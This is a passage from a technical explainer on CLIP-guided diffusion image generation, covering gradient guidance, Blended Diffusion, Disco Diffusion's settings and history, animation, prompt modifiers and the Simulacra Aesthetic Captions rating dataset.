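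A value of 1.3 in the denoised estimate contributes 0.09 to the mean, and any value between −1 and 1 contributes nothing.

The code next computes the gradient of these terms with respect to $x_{\text{in}}$, and the port seems to contain a mistake here. It computes the range penalty from $\hat x_0$, which doesn't depend on $x_{\text{in}}$ ($x_{\text{in}}$ depends on $\hat x_0$), so the penalty adds nothing to the gradient. The picture is the same whether the penalty's weight is 150, the default, or zero. The smoothness penalty does work, but its default weight is zero. With the standard settings and no starting image, therefore, only CLIP's gradient steers the sampler.

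Finally, the program carries the gradient back from $x_{\text{in}}$ to $x_t$, partly through the diffusion network and partly straight through the mixing formula, and reverses its sign so that the loss falls. If any entry is not a valid number, it skips guidance for that step. If the gradient's typical size (its root mean square) exceeds 0.05, it scales the whole gradient down to 0.05. The sampler can then use the result where Dhariwal and Nichol used the classifier's gradient, with $g=-\nabla_{x_t}L$ and the scales already included:

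$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\Sigma\,g$$

Some samplers add no fresh noise, so they have no variance to multiply the gradient by. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol change the predicted noise from $\epsilon_\theta$ to $\epsilon_\theta-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$.

### What the diffusion network does to CLIP's gradient

Sending the gradient back through the diffusion network takes memory and time, but it also filters out some of the patterns that make adversarial images. Suppose that the estimate were exactly the average of all finished images still possible, and that CLIP scored only this estimate. With the change to the predicted noise above, one guided step would then change the estimate by

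$$\Delta\hat x_0=-\lambda\,C_t\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}L_{\text{CLIP}}$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of those possible images. It records how much each colour value still varies among them, and how closely it varies with every other value.

Suppose a picture has just two pixels, both part of a sky that could still be dark or light. The two always have the same brightness, with a variance of 0.25, so every entry of $C_t$ is 0.25. If CLIP's gradient is $(1,-1)$, which would lighten the first pixel and darken the second, multiplying it by $C_t$ gives $(0,0)$ and neither pixel changes. If the gradient is $(1,0)$, which would lighten only the first, the product is $(0.25,0.25)$ and the whole sky becomes lighter. Fine speckle is rare in photographs, so a good diffusion model suppresses most of it but allows broad changes that do occur in photographs.

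Real networks only approximate this. The mixing formula also gives CLIP's gradient a second route to $x_t$ that bypasses the network, and by step 100 that route has a weight of 0.68. And the filter can't help with errors in directions in which real photographs vary. For example, the dog that scored as a cat in Liu and colleagues' test had changed only slightly in colour, and real dogs vary in colour too.

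### Layout first, texture last

The noise also determines when each part of the picture takes shape. At step 750, the image has an amplitude of 0.058 in $x_t$ and the noise almost 1, so a single pixel contains almost no usable information. Averaging over a block of 64 by 64 pixels reduces the noise 64-fold, to about 0.016, but leaves a brightness difference of about 0.058 between sky and ground if the original difference was 1. The network can therefore locate the horizon at this step, but can't yet detect details as small as an eye.

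Early in sampling, the denoised estimates passed to CLIP are correspondingly vague. Hugging Face's *Diffusion Course documentation* plots these estimates beside the noisy images, and the first ones are poor. CLIP's gradient at this stage influences where the sky, the ground and the main object go, but it is computed from blurred colour patches. Once the broad shapes have emerged from the noise, few of the images still possible have a different layout, so $C_t$ has little variance left in directions that would change the layout, and later gradients can hardly alter it. A second horizon or a misplaced head from the early steps will usually stay, even if CLIP would have scored the finished picture higher without it. Later steps mostly determine texture and small detail.

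OpenMMLab's default settings follow the same order. For the first 400 of 1,000 steps, 12 of the 16 views show the whole frame and four show smaller crops. For the remaining 600, the numbers are reversed. The Replicate program's smoothness penalty affects only the last half of the run, according to its list of settings. A later speed-up option for the program uses half the cutouts in the middle 40 percent of the run and all of them only in the final 30 percent. That schedule would make sense if extra crops of a blurred estimate add little.

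A test with scribbles shows the order more directly. In *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2021) drew a rough red shape on a photograph, added noise, and used a guided model to turn the shape into a blanket. When they added enough noise for the model to run the last 80 of 100 steps, only the scribble's main red colour survived and the results varied widely. When the model ran only the last 20 steps, the scribble hardly changed.

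### Setting the guidance scale

The Replicate documentation recommends a scale of about 1,000 to 2,000 for most of its diffusion models. This is far above Dhariwal and Nichol's 10, but the units differ. The spherical loss falls by about 0.136 when the cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, that difference makes the image with the higher cosine $e^{136}$ times as probable, before accounting for how natural each image is. CLIP's own probabilities, at the lowest temperature its training allowed, would give a factor of $e^{10}$. If one ignores the competing captions in CLIP's training objective, a scale of 1,000 is therefore roughly equivalent to $s=14$ in Dhariwal and Nichol's formula, and 2,000 to $s=27$.

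If the scale is too low, the diffusion model produces an image typical of its training data, which for the usual models was ImageNet, and the prompt changes little more than the colours. Dhariwal and Nichol's results at a scale of 1 also show that, at an intermediate scale, the classifier guiding the sampling can rate an image as a match for the target when people do not.

If the scale is too high, the shift can become large compared with the random spread of a step, and the straight-line approximation then fails. The image can also move to colours and patterns absent from the diffusion model's training data, which makes the model's next prediction an unreliable correction. Variety also falls. In Dhariwal and Nichol's table, raising the scale from 1 to 10 lowered recall for both models. Their finding that a tenfold scale produced no adversarial images may not apply to CLIP, because their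 classifier, unlike CLIP, was trained on noisy images at every step.

Users had to find the right value by trial and error. Replicate warns that generation can be unstable and that some captions need different values for the guidance scale and both penalties. For a 64-pixel model with a different noise schedule, it suggests starting from 5, about 200 times lower, "for unclear reasons". OpenMMLab's version is less sensitive to the guidance scale because it limits the gradient. Once CLIP's gradient alone exceeds a size of 0.05, doubling the scale from its default of 5,000 makes no difference.

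### Bigger pictures, cheaper gradients

Crowson's first notebook, "CLIP guided diffusion HQ 256x256", used the version of OpenAI's 256-pixel ImageNet model that needs no class label. OpenAI's 512-pixel model required a label, so Crowson trained it further to work without one. Avrahami's group instead gave the model a class vector of zeros for their larger images.

Computing the gradient was the most computationally demanding part. A program that only samples can discard each layer's results as it goes. One that differentiates back to $x_t$ has to keep them for the whole diffusion network and for CLIP, then run both networks backwards, at every one of several hundred steps. Replicate's *k-diffusion*, a later program based on Crowson's work, still carries a warning that it runs slowly for this reason.

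In November 2021, Crowson posted a remedy, a smaller secondary diffusion model used only to produce denoised estimates for CLIP. (OpenMMLab's code links to the post, whose ID number dates it to 22 November.) The large model still predicts the noise for the sampling step, but the program no longer has to differentiate through it, because CLIP's gradient runs back through only the small model. The drawback is that CLIP now scores the small model's estimate instead of the large model's. Where the two differ, for example because the small model's estimate doesn't yet show an animal's legs, the gradient corrects a picture that the large model wasn't going to produce. Disco Diffusion adopted the secondary model despite this drawback.

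A programmer known as nshepperd rewrote the scripts in JAX, a Google library for fast numerical computing on graphics cards and Google's own chips. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for this version, *jax-guided-diffusion*, dates the repository to 13 August 2021. Replicate also credits nshepperd with a third penalty, against excessive saturation, for samplers that add no fresh noise. In OpenMMLab's code, this penalty measures how far the mixed image's colours fall outside the valid range, so its gradient does reach the picture, but its default weight is zero.

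### Blended Diffusion

Avrahami and colleagues wrote their paper, submitted on 29 November 2021, while the notebooks were still changing. They wanted to edit one region of a real photograph and leave the rest unchanged. The user supplies the photograph, a mask and a text prompt such as "a dog".

They first tried CLIP guidance with an added penalty for changing the background:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_{\text{bg}}L_{\text{bg}}$$

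$L_{\text{bg}}$ compares the old and new backgrounds by their pixels and their perceptual features. At a weight of 100 the whole photograph changed, at 1,000 a dog appeared but the background still changed somewhat, and at 10,000 no dog appeared. Pasting the edited region back into the original didn't work either. In one attempt the model drew a dog with its head inside the mask and most of its body outside, so pasting cut off most of the body.

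Blended Diffusion instead pastes at every step, while both images are still noisy. It starts from the photograph with enough noise for 75 of 100 steps and repeats the following:

1. Compute the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$.
2. Make 16 copies of it and tilt each one at random, together with the mask.
3. Measure the cosine distance between the text and the masked part of each copy, and average the gradients.
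4. Take a guided sampling step, which gives a foreground image $x_{\text{fg}}$.
5. Add noise to the original photograph until it matches the new noise level, which gives $x_{\text{bg}}$.
6. Combine the two with the mask $m$:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x_{\text{fg}}+(1-m)\odot x_{\text{bg}}$$

The combined image may have a visible seam, but the next denoising step tends to remove it. At the end, the program copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, so the background is identical by construction. (As printed, the algorithm adds the gradient of the distance, which would push the image away from the text. Presumably a minus sign got lost.)

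The random copies matter because diffusion alone didn't prevent adversarial images. Avrahami's group found that CLIP guidance often lowered the loss without changing what the picture showed. Paint By Word, an earlier masked editor, had the same problem with a GAN and used an evolutionary search instead of gradients. Avrahami's group kept the gradient but averaged it over the copies, much as the notebooks did with cutouts.

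To test this, they ran the same edits twice from the same random seed, with and without the copies. For prompts such as "sausages" and "huge avocado", the images made with copies look more natural and fit the scene better. Using the same seed removes one source of random variation, but nobody rated the pairs or counted how often the copies helped.

They did run a user study comparing Blended Diffusion with three other methods. Avrahami and colleagues asked 35 people to rate edits from 1 to 5:

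| Method | Realism | Background kept | Match to the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paint By Word | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| VQGAN+CLIP with a mask | 1.94 | 3.37 | 3.01 |
| CLIP-guided diffusion with a background penalty | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| Blended Diffusion | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.63 |

Blended Diffusion's lead is statistically significant on every measure. But the participants saw only six test cases, all taken from the Paint By Word paper, whose code wasn't available, and the input pictures were generated by a GAN. The tiny p-values are strong evidence that people agreed about these six cases, but much weaker evidence of how the methods would compare on other photographs.

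The second and third rows are more relevant to the notebooks. Both methods use CLIP's gradient and try to preserve the background, but one decodes a VQGAN grid and the other samples from a diffusion model. Diffusion scored 1.56 points higher on realism and 0.85 higher on match to the text, and took 27 seconds per image instead of 78 on the same card. The generator may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers mention random copies for both diffusion methods but not for VQGAN+CLIP. Still, this comparison is better evidence for the move to diffusion than side-by-side pictures.

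The published results were also selected from many samples. For each edit, Avrahami and colleagues generated 64 images, ranked them with CLIP and picked the best of the top ten by hand. They did the same for the baselines they could run. They found that the top fifth of the ranking was almost always better than the bottom fifth, but the first image wasn't always better than the second. Generating the 64 images took about six minutes on four graphics cards.

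Later researchers tested Blended Diffusion against their own methods. *TextIR* (2023), a paper on restoring damaged images from a text description, shows a bald head that Blended Diffusion filled in with the wrong skin colour. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) describes a different problem, with diffusion models that work on compressed images. The compression loses detail, so the edited region blends poorly with the original.

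Several failures came from CLIP. For the prompt "rubber toy", Avrahami and colleagues' program sometimes produced a sign with the word "rubber" on it, so CLIP's bias toward written words persisted even with a better generator. In another picture, the grapes beside a leopard are far too large. CLIP could not detect this mistake because the program gave it only the masked region, which did not include the leopard.

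## Disco Diffusion and its settings

Disco Diffusion was a notebook that combined CLIP-guided diffusion with random crops, several CLIP models at once, and animation. In the README, its makers call it a "frankensteinian amalgamation of notebooks, models and techniques". A programmer known as Somnai released the first version in October 2021, and Adam Letts (gandamu) later added 3D animation and maintained the code. They built on a notebook by Katherine Crowson that others had already modified. Daniel Russell had looked for settings that needed only 15 to 100 steps instead of 1,000, Dango233 and nshepperd had improved short runs, and Vark had added the code for loading several CLIP models together.

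The repository's changelog gives these dates:

| Version | Date | Main additions | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 October 2021 | Simpler interface, saved settings | Somnai |
| 2 | 22 November 2021 | Crowson's secondary diffusion model | Somnai |
| 3 | 24 December 2021 | New cutout method, fix for black images | Dango233, Somnai |
| 4 | January 2022 | Zoom animation, keyframes | Somnai, Chigozie Nri |
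| 4.1 | 14 January 2022 | Video input | Somnai |
| 5 | 20 February 2022 | 3D animation | Adam Letts |
| 5.1 | 30 March 2022 | Turbo mode for faster animation | Chris Allen, Adam Letts |
| 5.2 | 10 April 2022 | Stereo video for VR headsets | Tom Mason |
| 5.3 | 10 June 2022 | Symmetry, a larger CLIP model | nshepperd, huemin, Dmitrii Tochilkin |
| 5.4 | 14 June 2022 | Smoother video input | Alex Spirin |
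| 5.5 | 11 July 2022 | More CLIP models, diffusion models for pixel art and watercolour | Chris Scalf, KaliYuga |
| 5.6 | 13 July 2022 | Diffusion model for portraits | Felipe3DArtist |
| 5.7 | 31 December 2022 | Repair of 3D mode | Steffen Moelter |

The notebook's changelog is more detailed and lists 3D animation under an interim version, 4.9, dated 5 February. After Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, the only new version fixed a fault caused by an update to another program. People kept bookmarking the code with stars on GitHub, though, and Ecosyste.ms (2024) lists 7,467 of them.

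### What the settings change

Nearly every setting is a weight, a limit or a count in the guided sampling loop. *Basic disco diffusion with masks, command line only* (htoyryla, 2022) is a modified copy of Disco Diffusion 5.4 that shows what each setting does. The table gives the usual defaults and the effects users could expect.

| Setting | Default | Too low | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
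| Guidance scale | 5,000 | The prompt has little effect | Distorted shapes, areas of solid white, black or garish colour |
| Steps | 250 | Rough picture, little detail | Long wait for little improvement |
| Skipped steps | 10 | Sometimes blown-out colours | Unfinished picture |
| Skipped steps with a starting image | About half of all steps | Only its colours and rough layout survive | Only its texture changes |
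| Starting-image weight | 1,000 | The starting image gets lost | The picture hardly changes |
| Gradient clamp | 0.05 | Muted colours, weak guidance | Harsh contrast |
| Smoothness penalty | 0 | Gritty surfaces | Fine texture disappears |
| Saturation penalty | 0 | Oversaturated colours | Dull colours |
| Range penalty | 150 | No effect | No effect |

Users learned to raise the guidance scale in proportion to the picture's area, for example from 5,000 to 7,500 when going from 512 by 512 pixels to 512 by 768. This rule makes sense because CLIP's input stays the same size, so when a picture has 1.5 times as many pixels, each pixel's share of the gradient is about two-thirds as large.

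Turning on another CLIP model also strengthens the guidance, because the program adds the models' gradients without dividing by the number of models. If the gradients are similar in size and direction, going from three models to four has about the same effect as raising the guidance scale by a third.

Prompt weights can change the strength of guidance too. The program divides all weights by the absolute value of their sum, so weights of 1 and −0.9 become 10 and −9, and each prompt pulls or pushes ten times as hard. (The code also passes the weight to CLIP as part of the text. For "sky:-1", the text encoder receives the colon and the number as well as the word.)

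The clamp applies to the whole gradient, including the penalties, so once it is active, doubling only the guidance scale makes the penalties relatively weaker. Users could test whether the clamp was active by turning it off. If the picture changed drastically, the guidance scale was probably too high.

The same limit allows much larger changes early in a run than later. DDIM, the default sampler, uses the gradient to change the predicted noise. A gradient of typical size $g$ then shifts the denoised estimate by

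$$\Delta\hat x_0=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,g$$

With $g=0.05$ and colours from −1 to 1, the shift is nearly 8 at the first of 250 steps, about 5 after ten skipped steps, 0.16 halfway through, and 0.005 when a tenth of the run remains. By default the program doesn't force the estimate back into the valid range. Later steps recompute the estimate and can undo much of an early shift, but the size of the early shifts may explain why skipping more steps sometimes prevented blown-out colours. Skipping the first ten loses almost nothing, because the noisy image still contains the picture at less than 1 percent of its full amplitude at that point.

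Using more steps makes each one smaller. For a given gradient size, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the lasting effect of each, so the total guidance stays about the same. The guidance is less noisy, though, because it is spread over twice as many sets of random crops. More fresh noise requires more steps. Without any, 50 to 75 steps could give a decent picture, while the maximum amount required around 250 or more.

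When given a starting image, the program adds noise to it and begins the run partway through, so the number of skipped steps determines how much of the image survives. The starting-image weight then adds a penalty at every later step for moving away from that image. The penalty is calculated with LPIPS, a network separate from CLIP, which compares the perceptual features of the current picture and the starting image.

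The smoothness and saturation penalties need large weights because both are averages over the whole image. A 1,280 by 768 pixel image has 2,949,120 colour values, so even with a weight of 20,000, the saturation penalty gives each value outside the valid range a gradient of only about 0.007, no matter how far out of range it is. By comparison, the clamp's limit for the total gradient is 0.05.

The range penalty has no effect in htoyryla's copy for the same reason as in OpenMMLab's port, so the mistake probably came from Disco Diffusion itself. Users believed that lower values gave vibrant, poster-like pictures and higher values muted ones. Two runs with different random seeds usually differ in colour anyway, so it is easy to see an effect where there is none. A fair test would keep the seed fixed and change only one setting.

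Some users organized systematic comparisons. Ethan Smith wrote a guide to the settings that included advice on running a good study, and set up a spreadsheet where others could sign up for experiments. Users also exchanged complete sets of settings. *majesty diffusion*, a related notebook to which Dango233 contributed, came with a library of these, some named after the people who shared them.

### Overview cuts and inner cuts

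Dango233's cutout method gives CLIP both overview cuts, which contain the whole frame, and inner cuts, which are random squares from inside it. By default, 12 of the 16 cuts are overview cuts for the first 40 percent of the sampling schedule, and 12 are inner cuts after that. OpenMMLab's port uses the same default schedule.

An overview cut contains little detail. For a picture of 1,280 by 768 pixels, the program adds black bars above and below to make a square, then shrinks the square to the 224 by 224 pixels that CLIP takes as input. The bars take up 40 percent of the result. An object 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 17 pixels, which is perhaps enough to recognize a lighthouse but not its windows.

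Inner cuts measure between 224 and 768 pixels on each side, with an average of 496. They show more detail but never the full width of the frame. Raising a power setting, which works like the exponent $p$ in VQGAN+CLIP's crop rule, makes them smaller. Some users raised it from the default of 1 to 10, which lowers the average side to about 273 pixels. If the inner cuts are too small or too numerous, the picture can turn into a mosaic of separate scenes.

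Inner cuts encourage repeated objects, as the random crops in VQGAN+CLIP did. Suppose the prompt asks for one boat, and the picture has a boat 128 pixels wide and high exactly in the centre. All overview cuts contain the whole boat, but only about 48 percent of inner cuts do. With the default schedule, about 87 percent of all cuts contain the whole boat in the early phase, and about 61 percent do later. A second boat could raise the score of many of the remaining cuts.

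The schedule therefore keeps this incentive weak while the layout is forming. By the time inner cuts dominate, too little noise remains for the sampler to add a large object easily, though it can still turn a rock into a small boat. Using mostly inner cuts from the start would remove this protection. Skipping half the steps also removes it, because the run then begins after the phase with 12 overview cuts. This matters less with a starting image, which supplies the layout.

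The settings are meant to make a share of the inner cuts greyscale during the first 40 percent of the run, to help CLIP's gradient form shapes and edges, and none after that. However, the code always makes at least one inner cut greyscale, even when the share is set to zero.

To make the overview cuts, the program copies the whole frame 12 times and applies random changes to the batch. The image library draws only one random flip, one rotation and one colour change per batch, so the 12 copies are identical except for some faint noise and hardly reduce the randomness of the gradient. Their main effect is to give the whole frame 12 times the weight of a single inner cut, which the program could have achieved by scoring one copy and multiplying its score by 12.

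### 48,000 CLIP evaluations for one picture

The defaults in htoyryla's copy include three CLIP models (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and RN50) and 16 cuts at every point in the schedule. The default configuration of *floral diffusion*, a program derived from Disco Diffusion, has the same models and cuts, and sets the number of batches per step to 4. MMagic, the library that contains OpenMMLab's port, uses 250 steps in its example. One picture therefore requires

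$$250\times4\times16\times3=48{,}000$$

With the later default settings, a Disco Diffusion run needed 48,000 CLIP evaluations, or 46,080 if it skipped its first ten steps. A VQGAN+CLIP run of 400 iterations with one CLIP model needed 12,800. An old table of defaults left in the notebook lists 100 steps and two batches. With three CLIP models, those settings required 9,600 evaluations, a fifth of 48,000.

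The program processes the four batches one after another, so it needs memory for only 16 cuts at a time but takes almost four times as long for this part of the work. This let people whose graphics cards had little memory still use the full number of cuts. The writer Robin Sloan found that notebooks of this kind described the number of cuts as a key influence on both quality and memory use.

Much of this work was unnecessary. The program could have scored one overview cut per batch and given it the weight of the 12 or 4 it replaced, leaving 5 cuts per batch in the first 100 steps and 13 in the other 150. This would have required 29,400 evaluations, nearly 40 percent fewer, and produced almost the same gradient.

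Generating an image took from about five minutes to more than an hour, depending on the settings and the graphics card Google's service happened to assign. Users therefore often tried prompts with fewer steps and raised the number once they liked the result.

### Animation

Disco Diffusion makes an animation frame by frame, with each finished frame as the starting image for the next. In 2D mode the program shifts, rotates and enlarges the last frame. For a pixel at position $u$, a shift $d$, a rotation $R$ and a zoom factor $z$ around the centre $c$, the new position is

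$$u'=c+zR\,(u+d-c)$$

At a zoom of 1.05 per frame, everything doubles in size about every 14 frames, or 1.2 seconds at the default rate of 12 frames per second. If the user zooms out, the program fills the empty border by wrapping the picture around, so the next frame starts with copies of the old one at its edges. This wrapping is another source of repeated objects, unrelated to CLIP.

A uniform zoom looks like moving towards a flat poster. For 3D mode, Letts combined the outputs of AdaBins and MiDaS, two networks that estimate depth from a single picture. The program places each pixel at its estimated depth, moves a virtual camera and projects the scene back onto a flat image. If the camera moves forward by $\Delta$, the distance of a point at depth $D$ from the centre of the image grows by a factor of $D/(D-\Delta)$. For a step of 0.5, the factor is 1.33 at a depth of 2 but only 1.05 at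 a depth of 10, so nearby objects pass faster than distant ones.

The warped frame is blurred where the program enlarged it and has gaps or smears where the camera reveals something new. The program adds noise to this frame and, by default, skips the first 60 percent of the 250 diffusion steps, so the frame starts scaled to 0.44 of its amplitude, with noise at 0.90. The remaining 100 steps redraw the detail, while a penalty keeps the result close to the warped frame. Skipping fewer steps makes the video flicker, because each frame turns out differently. Skipping more leaves too little noise to create new detail, so a long zoom becomes steadily blurrier.

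Small errors also accumulate from frame to frame. If each frame lost 1 percent of its brightness, the hundredth frame would have about 37 percent left. Letts added a brightness correction in version 4.9 because animations were gradually going dark.

With 60 percent of the steps skipped, the phase dominated by overview cuts runs only for the first frame. In later frames, 12 of the 16 cuts are inner cuts at every step, which makes the program more likely to draw the prompt's subject again wherever the camera reveals an empty area. This is probably one reason similar buildings or creatures keep appearing in many zoom videos.

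The notebook recommends a single batch per step for animation. At that setting, ten seconds of video take about 583,000 CLIP evaluations, the same as 12 still pictures at the default settings. Chris Allen's turbo mode reduces computation further by running diffusion only once every two to six frames. It warps the frames in between and blends them towards the next diffused frame.

For video input, Alex Spirin's method estimates how each point moves from one frame of the original video to the next, and warps the last generated picture in the same way. By default, the next frame starts from a blend of 99.9 percent warped picture and 0.1 percent original video. This keeps brushstrokes attached to a moving face instead of redrawing them at random. *Old Sights, New Visions* (Cole, 2022), a master's thesis on diffusion-based video, still described it as a challenge to make results both coherent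 over time and visually varied.

Some artists liked Disco Diffusion's style. Kirsten Zirngibl collected her zoom animations in *Disco Diffusion Dives Video* (2022). She found the program much slower than Stable Diffusion, but with a dreamlike charm that many newer models, aimed at realism, lacked.

### PyTTI

PyTTI developed in parallel with Disco Diffusion. According to PYTTI-Tools, Henry Rachootin, known as sportsracer48, built PyTTI by combining the important parts of several of the most interesting variants of Crowson's earlier notebook. For several months he shared it only with his Patreon supporters, partly to avoid a flood of requests for technical help. He released the last closed test version, "pytti 5 beta", in late November 2021, about a month after the first version of Disco Diffusion.

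A few weeks later David Marx, who had recently quit his job and had plenty of time, offered to tidy up the code. The work grew into PYTTI-Tools, with its own documentation. Disco Diffusion spread as a free notebook that a dozen or so people extended in public, while PyTTI was for months one person's project with a paying audience.

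## Prompt wording, human selection and early preference data

According to Crowson and colleagues, VQGAN+CLIP users who were unhappy with a picture strongly preferred changing the prompt to changing the settings or the code, and they tried new wording until they liked the result. Many also stopped a run early, edited the unfinished picture by hand and restarted the program from the edited version. Crowson's team drew this from casual conversations and interviews with users and from watching people at work. They didn't study it systematically, so there are no figures for how common each habit was.

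The user was in effect running a second search around the program's gradient search. If $x^*(c,z_0)$ is the image that the program reaches from the prompt $c$ and the starting point $z_0$, the user was looking for

$$\max_{c,\,z_0}\;u\big(x^*(c,z_0)\big)$$

where $u$ is how much the user likes the picture. No model computes $u$, so it has no gradient. The user has to wait for each image, look at it and guess what to change.

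Editing a half-finished picture changes the search's starting point, $z_0$. This can help because a gradient search tends to settle near where it starts, as with the dog that scored as a cat. Someone can paint out a second boat, even though the picture may score higher with two, and restart the search from an image it might never have reached. As with any starting image, a long run can undo the edit and bring the boat back.

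### Words that move the target

A few months after CLIP's release, a user named jbustter found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for 3D video games. ML Berkeley traces the discovery to the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, and says prompts soon grew longer. One prompt for a small hut in a blizzard ended with "trending on artstation | unreal engine". ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators show their work.

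Such a phrase changes what the program optimizes. Let $f(x)$ be the image's embedding, $g$ the embedding of the plain prompt and $g'$ that of the prompt with the added phrase, all scaled to length 1. The new score is

$$f(x)\cdot g'=f(x)\cdot g+f(x)\cdot(g'-g)$$

The first term is the old score. The second is higher for images whose embeddings point in the direction $g'-g$, whatever the images show. If CLIP's training data linked "unreal engine" to polished game graphics, this term pulls the picture towards that look.

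The vertical bar in the hut prompt further strengthens the effect of "unreal engine", because the notebooks treated the text on each side as a separate prompt with its own loss. With equal weights, the phrase counts as much as the whole description of the hut. Cutouts probably strengthen it too, because a rendering style can show in every crop, while the hut appears in only some of them.

Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, sorted the parts of such prompts into six types:

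| Type | Example | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject term | "an old car in a meadow" | Says what to show |
| Style modifier | "oil on canvas", "by Francisco Goya" | Sets a medium, period or artist |
| Image prompt | The web address of a picture | Gives a visual target |
| Quality booster | "award-winning", "highly detailed" | Makes the picture look better |
| Repeating term | "space whale. a whale in space" | Strengthens a subject or style |
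| Magic term | "control the soul" | Adds surprise |

To compile this list of modifier types, Oppenlaender used VQGAN+CLIP from 4 October to 31 December 2021, starting at least one session per working day on average. Google's free tier allowed about two hours a day. He made 885 images, or about 14 per working day, followed and joined discussions on Twitter, and read guides written by users. He regrouped the modifiers whenever he found a new type, and after some weeks he found no more. He takes this as a sign that the list is complete, but he did the sorting alone, and many artists, especially those who sold their pictures, kept their prompts secret.

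The categories also overlap. Users often added the name of Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary fantasy illustrator, to get rich texture and detail rather than his style. The default prompt in Disco Diffusion combines his name with that of the painter Thomas Kinkade and the phrase "Trending on artstation". One of Oppenlaender's own prompts puts Rutkowski's name after "ufo landing, daguerreotype". This prompt works as a set of controls but makes little sense as a description, since a daguerreotype is a nineteenth-century photograph.

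### What the examples show about modifiers

The evidence is best for artists' names. Crowson and colleagues made six images from prompts such as "a painting by" followed by a name, then ran each through Google's reverse image search. The closest match was always a real painting by that artist. This check doesn't rely on CLIP's own score, but six images is a small sample, and the researchers admit that the pictures often lacked cohesion.

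The evidence that quality boosters work consists mostly of examples. Oppenlaender started with the prompt "ufo landing" and added "daguerreotype", "trending on /r/art" (a Reddit forum) and Rutkowski's name in stages. He kept the random seed and settings the same, so the changes in the picture must come from the words. But any change of wording alters the picture, and a single series can't show that these words reliably improve it. The VQGAN in this test was also trained on paintings from the WikiArt website, which must have influenced the look of all four images. Crowson and colleagues report that in exploratory tests, rewording a prompt changed the quality of the picture but not how well it matched the text. They left these comparisons out of their paper.

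Why the modifiers work is less certain. ML Berkeley conjectured that CLIP "likely" saw many game images captioned "rendered in Unreal Engine", but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't released the training images. A few observations fit this explanation. Prompts containing "love" tended to produce heart-shaped objects, which users removed by adding "heart" with a negative weight. VQGAN+CLIP also struggled to combine the style of the painter Zdzisław Beksiński with a particular subject, which Oppenlaender attributes to missing descriptions, since Beksiński never titled his works.

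The captions in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, also make the explanation plausible. They are alt texts, which websites attach to images for people who use screen readers. Buschek and Thorp show in *Models All The Way Down* that many site owners write them mainly to attract search engines. Such a caption may well both describe and praise the picture. Oppenlaender therefore advises users to imagine that their picture already exists on the web and to guess what people would have written about it.

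However, one of his technical explanations can't be right for VQGAN+CLIP. He expects "a very very very very beautiful landscape" to give a better image than the same prompt without the repetition, because language models get stuck in feedback loops when a phrase repeats. Those loops occur when a model generates text word by word, whereas CLIP's text encoder turns the whole prompt into one embedding without generating any text. Repetition may still shift that embedding in a useful direction, but he reports no comparison to show that it does.

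A test could separate the effect of a booster's meaning from the effect of adding any words by generating images for many prompts with the booster, without it, and with an irrelevant phrase of the same length, using the same seeds each time. People would have to rate the images without knowing which version of the prompt produced them. Oppenlaender warns that some of the community's habits may rest on folk theories, which are causal beliefs that may or may not be true.

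### Notebooks, bots and paid apps

This kind of trial and error is practical only when each attempt costs little. Crowson and colleagues observed that most people who developed the method further worked in notebooks, because many didn't see themselves as programmers and lacked the hardware to run the program at home. On EleutherAI's Discord server, a bot built by a user named BoneAmputee generated pictures for free on computers that the cloud company CoreWeave provided. The "unreal engine" phrase had turned up on the same server.

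More than a dozen commercial apps offered VQGAN+CLIP as a service, including NightCafe, Wombo Art and starryai. Crowson and colleagues count over 10 million uses across these sites but give no breakdown. They treat the number as proof that the method can handle whatever people type. The number is a better measure of demand than of quality, because a user who needs 20 attempts to get one good picture adds 20 to the total.

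Crowson and colleagues mention over 500 sales of pictures as NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), with single works fetching thousands of dollars. *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI* (Elliott, 2022) describes Botto, an image-generation project by Mario Klingemann that took in $1 million within weeks. Feedback from a community helped decide which images Botto made next.

### Simulacra Aesthetic Captions

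A user who keeps the best of ten pictures normally leaves no record of the other nine. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, set up a Discord bot to collect people's judgments of generated images. People typed a prompt, received images and rated them from 1 to 10. The resulting dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, was released in July 2022. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that it contains over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts, with over 176,000 ratings. All participants agreed to place their prompts, images and ratings in the public domain.

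Pressman, who wrote *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* as JD-P, wanted to use people's ratings of images to train models that guide generation towards what people prefer. The bot made its images with a diffusion model trained on captions, so the ratings don't directly measure how much people liked CLIP-guided pictures. It also enlarged its pictures with a program that, by his account, often ruined them, so some low ratings may reflect a bad enlargement of a good image.

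The ratings came from very few people. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports 294 raters, of whom the 50 most active gave 87.4 percent of the ratings, or roughly 3,100 each, compared with about 90 each for everyone else. Only 146,372 of the images have any rating, and most of those have just one. According to the dataset's documentation, the participants were mostly developers and enthusiasts of open-source AI, probably from the United States and Europe, whose taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

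### An aesthetic predictor on CLIP embeddings

Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, the non-profit organization behind LAION-5B, used these ratings to train a model that scores images nobody has rated. Training it takes three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder turns each rated image $x_i$ into an embedding $f(x_i)$ of 768 numbers.
2. **Fit.** The program looks for 768 weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that keep the predictions close to the ratings $r_i$:

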